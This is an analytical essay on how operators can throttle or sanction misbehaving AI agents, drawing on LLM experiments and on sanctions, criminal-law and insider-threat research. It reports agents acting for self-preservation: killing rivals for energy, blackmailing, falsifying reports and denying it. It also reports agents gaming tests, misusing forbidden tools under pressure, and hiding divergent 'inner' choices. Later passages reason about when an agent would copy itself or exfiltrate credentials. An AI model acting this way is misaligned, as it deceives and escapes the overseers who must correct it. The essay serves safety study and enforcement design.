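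PropensityBench provides less direct evidence. One of its four subject areas, self-proliferation, includes forbidden tools for acquiring resources, making copies and evading detection. Under pressure, models used the forbidden tool in an average of 52.8% of these scenarios, compared with 34.1% in biosecurity. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models less thoroughly against self-proliferation. But the agents used these tools to finish an assigned task, so the results show that they were willing to acquire resources improperly, not that they planned to store them in case of later cuts.

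### Desperate measures

In Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent trials, each agent could share its energy or kill the other and take its remaining energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%, and the other five models in none. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. In one logged attack, the agent apologised to its victim and said it needed the energy to survive.

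These rates come from very few trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the reported spread also fits six trials per condition, so 83.3% means five attacks in six trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, yet GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%, or one trial in six, though with samples this small the drop could be due to chance. The sentence eliminated attacks by Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that the attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. It is at least as plausible that GPT-4o completed the original prompt as a survival story, because that prompt described energy, death and killing without saying what the agent was for. The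 prompt also listed killing among the available moves and didn't forbid it.

In the simulation, as in the bargaining models, an agent in decline gains most by acting early. A killer takes its victim's remaining energy, which is 20 units at the start but at most 10 after ten steps. The published rates don't include the timing of the attacks, but one attacker described its own energy as critical, which suggests that it had waited.

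Another experiment in the same study is often relevant to fears about self-preservation but less so to scarcity. Agents had to fetch treasure from the north. When the route was safe, nearly all the models complied every time. When it crossed a poisonous area that would soon kill the agent, compliance fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied in every trial. Refusal needn't mean that an agent valued survival more than the task, because an agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure may turn back because the task looks impossible.

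Each scenario in PropensityBench offers the agent a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which would complete the task. The instructions describe the damage the harmful tool would do and explicitly tell the agent not to use it. The safe tool then returns an error every time, with a message that the fault lies in the system behind it. The agent also comes under pressure from a series of messages about time, money, power, lost resources, self-preservation or weakening oversight. In the self-preservation series, the messages progress from rumors that the agent will be replaced to near certainty that it will be. Later messages also come from more senior people, up to executives and board members.

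Across 12 models, Sehwag and colleagues found that agents used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. The last column of the table gives the average number of messages the agent had received when it first used the harmful tool, excluding scenarios where it never did.

| Model | Without pressure | With pressure | Messages received at first misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
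| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 1.1 |

Most models first misused the harmful tool early, while the messages still described mild conditions, which suggests that severe deprivation wasn't the main cause. At the lowest intensity in the resource series, the agent still has 95% to 99% of its processing power. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate of misuse, so a loss of resources doesn't seem to have a unique effect. The agents most often justified using the harmful tool by saying they needed it to reach their objective, which points to the task as a cause.

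Agents probably gave in largely because the safe tool was broken. In the previous tests of rule-breaking by agents, shortcuts were also far more common when researchers had blocked the approved procedure. Pressure also gave agents more turns in which to give in, up to 156 with all 12 messages compared with at most 12 without pressure. Some of the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% may therefore reflect extra opportunities.

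If the agent gave up by declaring that it couldn't complete the task safely, it received the next, more insistent message. GPT-4o gave up at 52.1% of the pressure levels it faced but still used the harmful tool in nearly half of the scenarios. Operators who are withdrawing an agent's tools would do better to accept its statement that it can no longer do the job. Telling it that the task is cancelled, which was the most effective wording for a stop request, would serve the same purpose.

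Warnings were also much less effective when the harmful tool had a harmless name. For OpenAI's o4-mini, misuse rose from 15.8% to 59.3% after the researchers renamed the tool, although the instructions still identified it and described its consequences. An operator who relies on a written warning instead of removing a dangerous tool therefore takes a considerable risk, especially if the agent's safer tools have stopped working.

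### The "desperate" vector

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a mechanism behind this kind of behaviour. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers searched these for patterns that correspond to emotion concepts. They chose 171 words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, about 205,000 in all. They then recorded the model's activations on each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

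If a_e is the average activation over the stories for emotion e, the vector for that emotion is

v_e = a_e − (1/171) Σ a_f

where the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being stories. The researchers also removed the main patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral conversations. Most of their measurements come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

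The researchers checked in several ways whether the vectors track meaning. The "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely in the model's output. When a user reports taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector activates more strongly as the dose rises to dangerous levels, even though only a number in the message changes. To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers first scored 64 activities by how often the model preferred each one, using the Elo system that rates chess players. They then added the vectors to the model's activations while it was running, a technique called steering. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303.

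The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that critics on social media accused the company of treating technical functions as human experiences. Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings don't imply any subjective experience. Operators can make decisions about enforcement without settling whether Claude has such experience, because they need to know only whether the pattern appears when resources run low and whether it makes misconduct more likely.

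The vector did become active when Claude, deep into a coding session, noticed how fast it was using its token budget, but its response was harmless. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the model wrote, "I need to be efficient. Let me continue with the remaining tasks." An agent whose resources are being throttled might likewise drop unnecessary work, as its operators would hope.

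In a version of the blackmail scenario, the same vector first became active as Claude read desperate emails from the executive whose affair it could expose. Its activation rose sharply when Claude reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain" and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when Claude went back to routine emails.

Without steering, the model blackmailed someone in 22% of trials across a set of similar scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased the rate and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it, so the vectors had a causal effect. Anthropic ran this experiment on an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and notes that the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

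Other vectors had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, possibly because it removed the model's hesitation. In this experiment, making the model less nervous had the opposite effect from making it calmer.

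*Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, found smaller differences in the same direction. The model blackmailed in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. Differences of three to five points could easily be due to chance unless there were many trials, and a starting rate of 86% left little room for an increase.

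The researchers also gave Claude programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" vector rose after each failure and peaked as Claude considered cheating. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work on other lists. The vector subsided once the tests passed. Across a set of such tasks, steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it.

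This is close to the imaginary coding agent that makes failed tests look like passes. It suggests that cutting the agent's computing time while still requiring every test to pass could make matters worse, because a hard task might become impossible. Operators who cut the computing time would do better to require fewer passing tests as well.

Scarcity might lead to misconduct through the "desperate" vector. In the study, a shrinking budget activated this vector, and strengthening it increased cheating and blackmail. But the first result comes from a single example, in which the model behaved well, and the second comes from steering experiments that strengthened the vector artificially. To test whether scarcity leads to misconduct in this way, researchers would have to reduce an agent's real budget and measure both the vector and the misconduct.

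A slow decline may not build up pressure inside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors are mostly local, reflecting the emotion relevant to the current passage rather than a lasting state. The model can look back at earlier passages, so it could still keep track of a long run of losses. But an agent that lost half its budget last week might react only when something in its current text, such as a counter or an error message, brings up the loss. If so, operators could reduce the effect by changing a limit once and announcing the change once, instead of attaching a warning to every request.

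### Deception

*Survive at All Costs* follows an agent through a decline more directly than the other experiments do, and records what it does at each stage. The agent reads a company's raw financial data, calculates the year's results and reports them to the board. The agent is told that consecutive losses will lead to its dismissal, that it works autonomously, and that people may not fully monitor it.

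The researchers ran the experiment five times on each of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, GLM-4.5 and a large version of Qwen3. The table combines all 20 runs.

| Year | Company's result | Runs with a falsified report | Runs in which the agent overwrote the raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 | 7 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 | 9 |

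All the models reported correctly in the profitable years, so they were able to do the work. Falsification then rose from 35% of runs in the first year of losses to 70% in the third. The increase varied between models. GLM-4.5 went from none of its five runs to four, while Qwen3 stayed at two throughout. When the researchers confronted the models with evidence that they had altered the data, all except GLM-4.5 denied it. An instruction meant to prevent falsification had only a limited effect.

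The rising rate fits the view that deception grows as a decline continues, but there are other explanations. An agent that has falsified one year's report may find it harder to report truthfully the next year, because an honest report could expose the earlier falsification. Loss-making years also differ from good years in bringing both unwelcome news and the threat of dismissal. A model might falsify the accounts to please the board even if its own position were secure. Testing whether the threat matters would require a group of agents that report the same losses without it.

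The agent had an unusually good reason to lie, because its survival depended on figures that it reported itself and could edit. Operators might recreate this arrangement without noticing. If they throttle a coding agent for altering its test results and promise to restore its speed when the results improve, they reward it for altering them again. The promise is much safer if they measure the improvement with logs that the agent can't write to.

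The same researchers tested 20 models on SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 written dilemmas. Each dilemma offers a safe choice that may lead to the AI's shutdown and a risky choice that preserves the AI but harms other people. In one example, a more efficient competitor appears and the AI can secretly alter the competitor's test results. The model had to choose twice, once in a "superficial thought" that users would see and once in an "inner thought" that would stay hidden and guide its actions.

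Models often made different choices in their superficial and inner thoughts. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner thoughts, and Grok 4 in 2.7% and 68.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 67.9% of the dilemmas and almost never made the risky choice in an inner thought. These figures are weak evidence of hidden intentions, because asking a model for both a public thought and a secret one encourages it to make them different. One version of Qwen3-30B made them differ in the opposite direction, with the risky choice in 25.3% of its superficial thoughts and only 1.3% of its inner ones. The dilemmas also present a single crisis rather than a decline.

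In PropensityBench, models said no in more than 99% of scenarios when asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, but under pressure the same models used those tools in 10.5% to 79.0% of scenarios. A model may answer sincerely and then fail to follow the rule, so this isn't necessarily deception. Either way, operators can't establish how an agent will behave during a resource withdrawal by asking it whether it understands the restrictions.

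Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. When Sofroniew and colleagues reduced the "calm" vector, the model cheated and showed obvious agitation, including outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened the "desperate" vector, cheating increased by as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Anthropic proposes that developers could monitor the vectors and examine a model's outputs more closely when "desperate" rises. It also warns against training models to suppress emotional language, because they might learn to hide the underlying pattern instead of losing it.

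Monitoring of this kind could help during a gradual withdrawal, when the agent is still running and its operators have time to respond. It would also raise false alarms, as the token-budget example shows, and it requires access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model through another company's servers usually doesn't have that access.

### Role-play and older models

Most of these experiments place a model in a story. Masumori and Ikegami asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings" at every step, and Mohammadi and Yavari warned agents of a "personal crisis" when their power fell below 5 units. These prompts add language about survival to the shortage itself. A real rate limit produces a bare error message, which gives a model much less of a story to continue. The programming tasks in the emotion study are least affected by this problem because the model was doing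 ordinary work and nobody threatened it, but it still cheated.

Nearly all the models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models seem to resist stop requests less, so the rates of attack, hoarding and falsification may also have fallen, but greater general capability alone doesn't guarantee that. Across the 12 models in PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's rating on a public leaderboard and its safety under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the most capable models they tested, had the highest rate of misuse. An operator who wants to know how a current agent will react to shrinking resources therefore has to test that agent, preferably by cutting a real budget while it does its usual work.

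## What research on sanctions and penalties shows

Governments, courts and employers have long imposed losses on targets that can adapt, retaliate or give in. Their records cover real losses of access, both sudden and gradual, which the experiments on language models lack. Economic sanctions have the largest body of statistics, but researchers usually measure their success by whether the target changes its policy. The operators of a misbehaving agent need it to stop without doing damage first, even if it concedes nothing, so what targets do while the restrictions tighten matters at least as much as whether they eventually yield.

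### Sudden and incremental sanctions

An economic sanction restricts trade, finance or aid to press another country to change its behaviour. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues examined 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing the sanctions got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if it scored at least 3 on both. Sanctions succeeded in 34% of cases by this measure, although the countries imposing them got their way, for whatever reason, in 54%.

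*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* advises governments to "Slam the Hammer, Don't Turn the Screw", meaning they should impose sanctions at full strength from the start. It argues that slow escalation gives the target time to find other suppliers, build alliances and rally its population. In support, it reports that sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national product in successful cases and 1.6% in failures. Successful cases lasted 4.4 years on average, compared with 8.4 for failures.

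Neither average compares sudden sanctions with incremental ones, since a sanction of any cost can be imposed quickly or slowly. The figures on duration are especially hard to interpret. Suppose that 30 of 100 targets would give in to any sanction within a year and the other 70 never would. Every short case would then be a success and every long one a failure, even if the speed of escalation made no difference. Cases in which another major power helped the target lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with under six for the rest. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that causation runs both ways, since such help prolongs cases and long cases attract it.

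The most striking sudden embargo of the period, against Iraq, also fits the advice poorly. The United Nations imposed almost total sanctions within days of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. In December, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott predicted in the *Washington Post* that the sanctions would work, but Iraq was still in Kuwait when the war to expel it began in January. The costs to Iraq were so extreme that the averages above exclude them. Daniel Drezner's *How not to sanction* (2022) examines the sanctions that remained on Iraq until 2003 and those that the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018. Both did crippling damage without winning visible concessions, which Drezner blames partly on unclear demands. An AI agent would be in a similar position if its operators restricted it without saying what they wanted.

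Later research supports the view that sanctions work better when they impose heavier costs. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, analysed threats and imposed sanctions separately and found that severe costs to the target predicted success in both. The case against gradualism relies more on history. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, argues that slow escalation makes the countries imposing sanctions look uncommitted and gives the target time to find substitutes. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted its trade and credit in stages but never restricted oil, and Italy turned towards self-sufficiency. Germany, which faced only the prospect of League sanctions, spent the 1930s making its economy resistant to blockade.

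The German example suggests that targets may prepare for a sudden cut as well as a gradual one if they expect it. The argument for acting quickly therefore depends on surprise, which a government loses once it has used sanctions often enough for others to plan around them.

### Threats that never had to be carried out

Statistics on imposed sanctions leave out targets that gave in beforehand. A trade ban hurts both sides, so a target that would rather concede than endure one has good reason to concede as soon as it believes the threat. The targets that end up under sanctions therefore tend to be the stubborn ones. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, tested this with 195 cases in which the United States pressed other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or the environment. These disputes follow formal procedures, so threats are publicly recorded even when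 they are not carried out.

| Subject of the dispute | Cases | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environment | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

Some of the environmental successes came within days of the sanctions taking effect, when the target realised that the threat hadn't been a bluff.

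A larger dataset shows a smaller gap between the success rates of threatened and imposed sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. If negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, 262 of the 567 threats succeeded (46%), compared with 314 of the 845 imposed sanctions (37%). Under a stricter definition that requires the target to give in at least partly, the overall success rate falls from 41% to 27%. Robert Pape reassessed an earlier edition of the data that Hufbauer and colleagues use and put the success rate of imposed sanctions at only 5%. Because these results depend so heavily on the definition of success, they can't settle a fine question about timing.

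Threats also work better when they are believable and carrying them out would hurt the target. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) found that threats became much more effective as the expected cost to the target rose. *Sending a Message* (Peterson, 2012) found that countries facing American threats between 1971 and 2000 were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down against another country. There was weaker evidence that they gave in more readily if it had recently carried out a threat.

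A threat gives a target that would rather comply the chance to do so, but it also gives a target that would rather resist time to prepare. Drezner's figures mostly reflect the first kind of target, because they come from trade, labour and environmental disputes in which few governments would have considered violence. The operators of a coding agent that has falsified its test logs don't know which kind they are dealing with. States that want something badly often give no warning. *Salami Tactics*, an analysis of small territorial seizures, cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by taking it as by threatening to.

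### The oil embargo on Japan

American sanctions on Japan tightened gradually from 1939 and then abruptly in 1941. In July 1939 the United States gave Japan notice that it would end their commercial treaty. A year later it began to restrict exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap metal, and in September 1940 it banned exports of scrap iron and steel. Japan kept buying other oil and built up its stocks. On 26 July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. Japan had bought roughly four fifths of its oil from the United States, and within weeks it could buy almost none.

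The freeze stopped Japan's oil supply but left it with a stockpile. Admiral Osami Nagano, the naval chief of staff, told the emperor that the oil would last about two years, or a year and a half in wartime. Every month of negotiation therefore used up fuel that the navy would need if the talks failed. On 6 September, Japan's leaders agreed to decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October. They let that deadline pass, but in December they attacked Pearl Harbor and moved south towards the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

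Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended such a complete cut. The freeze order allowed officials to license individual purchases, and Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley have argued that officials such as Dean Acheson turned it into an embargo by not releasing the money. In *Threshold of War* (1988), Waldo Heinrichs presents the embargo as a more deliberate choice by Roosevelt, who wanted to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Anderson and Utley are right, the subordinates who enforced the freeze made it absolute, even though its designers could have adjusted it.

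Historians also disagree about how much the embargo caused the war. Michael Barnhart traces the conflict to a much older Japanese programme to gain control of the resources needed for a long war. Japan's leaders accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States on 2 July 1941, before the freeze. On this view, the embargo affected when Japan fought more than whether it fought. Japan's decision is still a clear example of the preventive motive in Fearon's and Powell's models, since its leaders expected to be weaker each month and chose to act while they could.

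The deadline arose because a stock was still available after the supply had stopped. Suppose operators block an agent from buying computing time but leave it 100 prepaid hours, of which it uses 5 a day. If the agent would need 60 hours to copy itself elsewhere, it has to begin within eight days or lose the option. An agent with a small but steady allowance and no reserve has no such deadline, nor does one that loses its supply and its reserve together. The calculation matters only for an agent that wants to escape and can plan that far ahead, but operators can avoid the problem with little effort by checking for balances, cached keys and reserved machines before they cut the supply.

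### Russia between 2014 and 2022

Western governments imposed sanctions gradually after Russia seized Crimea. *The Politics of US and EU Sanctions on Russia's Energy Sector* (Sakwa, 2014) describes how the European Union and the United States agreed on 6 March 2014 to a staged approach that began with suspending talks on closer cooperation. By September they had added limits on arms sales, oil technology and borrowing by Russian banks.

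Researchers disagree about whether this first round worked. Åslund and Snegovaya (2021), in *The impact of Western sanctions on Russia*, say it stopped a military offensive that Vladimir Putin had already announced. Christie (2016) is more cautious, saying that the limited sanctions and credible threats of more together restrained Russia, and suggests that stronger measures applied earlier might have done better. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024), in *The Economics of Sanctions*, also think the sanctions probably discouraged a further advance in 2014, because Russia wasn't ready for harsher financial measures.

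Russia used the following years to prepare. Its central bank raised its reserves from about $360 billion in the spring of 2015 to about $640 billion in February 2022, cut the share held in dollars, and bought gold and Chinese yuan. The country also developed its own payment cards and a messaging system for banks. Itskhoki and Ribakova call the result an "economic fortress" and conclude that mild sanctions that signal worse to come give the target an incentive to behave, but also time to prepare.

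Niemeier and Schneider (2024), in *Counterfactual coercion*, trained a statistical model on sanctions from 1989 to 2008 and used it to predict the results of different policies from 2009 to 2015. Their model implies that harsher European sanctions in 2014 could have won concessions from Russia. *Political sanctions*, the University of Konstanz's summary of the study, adds that they probably wouldn't have made Russia leave Crimea, and that harsher American sanctions would have achieved little because Russia's ties to the American economy were weaker. These projections are based on earlier sanctions against other countries, few of which resembled Russia, a nuclear power that sells oil and gas to the countries sanctioning it.

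A sudden measure defeated much of the preparation that eight years of gradual sanctions had encouraged Russia to make. Days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. They could do this because Russia had kept that money in their currencies and institutions. Russian officials had not expected them to go so far.

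Yet Russia's economy shrank only moderately in 2022 and grew by 3.6% in 2023, according to official figures. Its preparations don't fully explain this. Itskhoki and Ribakova note that the coalition took almost a year to reduce its purchases of Russian oil and gas, enforcement was weak, and war-related government spending was nearly 10% of national output. Russia could withstand the loss of its savings partly because it kept its main source of income.

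Similarly, the risk of throttling an agent gradually depends on whether the operators can see and reach whatever it stores. A spare key in the company's own vault is like Russia's frozen reserves, because the operators can revoke it with one command. A key to an outside account is more like gold in Moscow, which was out of the sanctioning governments' reach. Gradual enforcement is much riskier if the agent can build up reserves the operators can't reach, because each mild restriction then makes the next one less effective.

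### Penalties that leave nothing to lose

Criminal law theory offers a different argument against punishing every crime with the maximum penalty. George Stigler made it in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), although Cesare Beccaria had expressed the idea two centuries earlier. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, the law gives someone who has committed an assault no further reason to stop short of killing. Stigler called this missing incentive marginal deterrence.

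Let an offence bring a gain g, with probability p of detection and a penalty f. An offender who weighs up only these expected results prefers a worse offence (2) to a lesser one (1) when

g₂ − g₁ > p₂f₂ − p₁f₁

If both offences carry the same penalty and the same chance of detection, the right side is zero, and any additional gain from the worse offence is enough to make it the more attractive choice.

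Suppose the coding agent can gain 3 by altering its logs or 5 by copying a credential to an outside server, and has a 50% chance of being detected either way. Termination would make it lose 8, and its operators can't impose a larger loss.

| Policy | Alter the logs | Copy the credential | Do neither | Best choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate for either offence | −1 | 1 | 0 | Copy the credential |
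| Throttle for altered logs (a cost of 2), terminate for copying | 2 | 1 | 0 | Alter the logs |

The milder policy protects the credential but leads to more falsified logs. If the agent had no opportunity to copy anything, the harsher policy would be better, because it would deter the agent from falsifying logs. Operators can also keep the harsh policy and watch more closely for the serious offence, a solution that Steven Shavell examined in 1992. If they raise the chance of detecting a copied credential to 80%, copying is worth 5 − 6.4 = −1.4 to the agent, so it neither copies the credential nor falsifies logs. Marginal deterrence is therefore an argument for different expected penalties, which operators can create by changing the chance of detection while keeping the penalties the same.

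California's "three strikes" law provides evidence that severe, uniform penalties can prevent many offences but make some of the remaining ones worse. From 1994, it imposed 25 years to life for any further felony, even a fairly minor one, on offenders with two serious or violent convictions. Radha Iyengar's *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (2008) estimated that the law reduced criminal activity by 28% among people facing a third strike, but that when they did offend, the probability that the crime was violent rose by 9 percentage points.

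Termination with notice deters poorly, because the operators have nothing left to threaten while the agent can still act. Even without notice, an agent that has already altered its logs and knows that discovery means termination risks no further penalty by also copying a credential. A policy that distinguished between suspending an agent and deleting it would preserve some difference between penalties, if the agent cared about being resumed. It would not affect Thornley's neutral agents, which ignore the probability of shutdown.

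### Graduated sanctions and the regulatory pyramid

Elinor Ostrom found graduated penalties in communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. One is that penalties for breaking the rules depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. In some Japanese villages, a patrol that caught someone gathering from the common land out of season could demand cash and sake. Serious or repeated offences could lead to ostracism and eventually banishment.

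A bottle of sake is too small a penalty to deter much by itself. Ostrom's explanation is that most members are willing to follow the rules as long as others do. A small penalty shows an offender that the monitoring works and reassures everyone else that they aren't the only ones complying. A heavy penalty for someone who broke a rule in an emergency or by mistake could make that person resentful and less willing to cooperate.

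Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite applied similar reasoning to companies in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator begins with persuasion at the base, then moves up through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Persuasion works partly because the company knows the regulator can revoke its licence. Similarly, throttling an AI agent is more likely to change its behaviour if the agent can see that its operators are able to terminate it.

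The evidence for graduated penalties is decent but indirect. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of shared resources in 2010 and found Ostrom's features well supported overall. But mild penalties may be enough in some communities because their members already cooperate well, and communities that use mild penalties usually have several of the other features too.

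Experiments on probation in the United States have tested quick, reliable, small penalties, which are one element of gradual withdrawal. In a randomised trial in Hawaii, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) assigned 493 people either to ordinary probation, which tended to tolerate many violations before imposing a long sentence, or to the HOPE programme, which jailed them for a few days after each violation. Over a year, the police arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47% of the others. But when Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested the approach on about 1,500 people in four other states, it didn't significantly reduce arrests. Something else about Hawaii, perhaps its judge or how faithfully officials applied the rules, seems to have mattered more than the schedule of penalties.

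Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that climbing an enforcement pyramid takes time, so a regulator that controls a potentially catastrophic risk may have to begin near the top. The objection is especially relevant to capable agents. Step-by-step escalation makes sense only if the operators can tolerate the harm done at each step, so it could be reasonable for an agent that wastes computing time but not for one that has started copying its own weights.

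Graduated sanctions also depend on what regulators can infer from an offender's response. A company that ignores two warnings is probably not just careless. An AI agent that reforms after a mild cut in resources may have accepted the correction, or may have learned to falsify its logs more skilfully, so graduated sanctions work only as well as the monitoring that tells the two apart.

### What employees do before they leave

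Dismissed and departing employees resemble the coding agent more closely than governments or companies do. They hold passwords, know the systems, and may learn that they are losing their jobs before they leave. CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases of employees who harmed their employers, and its findings differ for theft and sabotage.

People who steal their employer's designs, source code or customer lists often do so when they are about to leave for another job. In CERT's cases, many took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. Most had access to it for their work, so no single download looked unusual. They had time to act before the employer knew they were going to resign. CERT researchers have therefore advised companies to search the logs for the weeks before a resignation as well as watching the weeks after it.

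Sabotage often follows a grievance. A 2005 study by CERT and the US Secret Service examined 49 attacks by insiders on computer systems in critical industries. A specific event or series of events triggered 92% of the attacks. It was the end of the person's employment in 47% and a demotion or transfer in 13%. Former employees and contractors carried out 59% of the attacks, and fewer than half of the attackers still had authorised access at the time. Some used accounts they had secretly created while they still worked there, and others used colleagues' passwords.

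An employer can therefore revoke a person's access on time and still fail to stop sabotage that the person prepared earlier. Omega Engineering, a manufacturer in New Jersey, abruptly dismissed its network administrator, Tim Lloyd, in July 1996. About three weeks later, code on the company's server deleted the programs that ran its production machines. In 2000, a jury convicted Lloyd of planting the code before he left.

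The 49 cases can't show whether gradual or abrupt removal is safer, because the study included only people who attacked and so can't give a rate. More attacks followed dismissals than demotions, but companies also dismiss far more people for misconduct than they demote. The cases are better evidence about access. A demoted administrator who keeps the old passwords has a new grievance and the same means of acting on it. Operators create the same situation when they take away an agent's minor tools first and its credentials last. The usual advice is to end a person's access at the moment of telling them, then look for accounts they might have created. This keeps the time between notice and loss of access as short as possible, and deals separately with anything the person prepared earlier.

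That advice is easier to apply to an agent in one respect, because operators can examine its whole environment and the record of its actions before they tell it anything, whereas employers can't search a former employee's home. But while an employee may need several evenings to copy a customer database, an agent with 200 copies might do the same in minutes, so even a notice period that seems negligible by human standards could give it enough time.

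### Memory, copies and allies

Nearly all these findings depend on targets that remember. The governments Peterson studied took account of what the United States had done to others, and the villagers Ostrom studied knew who had already paid a fine. *Deliberative Curation*, the protocol for knowledge bases edited by AI agents, addresses the fact that many agents keep nothing from one session to the next, so an agent penalized in one round may have no record of it in the next. Its escalating sanctions are therefore meant to deter only agents that keep state and attentive human operators, through visible steps towards a ban. For the rest, the same sanctions only contain the damage, as when a rate limit slows an agent's harmful edits without giving it a reason to make fewer.

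The protocol tries to compensate for agents' lack of memory by publishing each agent's status where the agent and its operator can look it up. This could restore some deterrence, but only if the agent checks its status and cares about it. Banning an identity also does an agent little social harm, as *Deliberative Curation* notes, whereas a banished villager lost neighbours and a livelihood. The argument is plausible but untested. The protocol was simulated with 100 artificial agents, but the simulation never triggered the graduated sanctions.

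Criminologists distinguish between deterring a person by punishing them and deterring others by example, and an agent's lack of memory rules out only the first. The coding agent could read the company's enforcement policy in its instructions at the start of every session and act on it without remembering any earlier penalty. But it can't learn from experience that the operators will enforce the policy. Steps that depend on such learning, like a first warning followed by a harsher second one, lose most of their purpose because the agent won't remember the first warning.

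Training can preserve the effects of a penalty in a different way. If developers train a model on episodes in which altering logs led to a loss of reward, they change how later versions behave. Deterrence only gives an offender a reason to act differently, but training might remove the tendency altogether, though Thornley's worry that such lessons may be too narrow applies here too. Models may also learn about enforcement from published accounts of how companies have treated earlier systems. That would be the closest equivalent to Peterson's finding, but nobody has shown that it has a comparable effect.

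Agents with memory respond best to graduated penalties, but they are also best able to prepare for the next step. Russia could build up its reserves over eight years because the same institutions pursued the same aim throughout. An agent that forgets everything between sessions can't carry out a plan of that length unless it leaves notes or files for later sessions. Deleting these during a throttle would make hoarding harder, but it would also erase the agent's record of why the operators had restricted it.

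Running many copies of an AI also weakens deterrence by reducing the penalty for being caught. If operators catch one of 200 copies and stop only that one, an agent that values the combined output of all its copies loses 0.5% of its capacity. Stopping all 200 makes the penalty 200 times as large. Punishing a whole group for one member's offence would be unjust among people, but copies of the same model with the same instructions are likely to share the fault, so operators have good reason to stop them all regardless of deterrence. A staged withdrawal that removes a few copies at a time weakens the deterrent and leaves the others running with whatever they have learned about the response.

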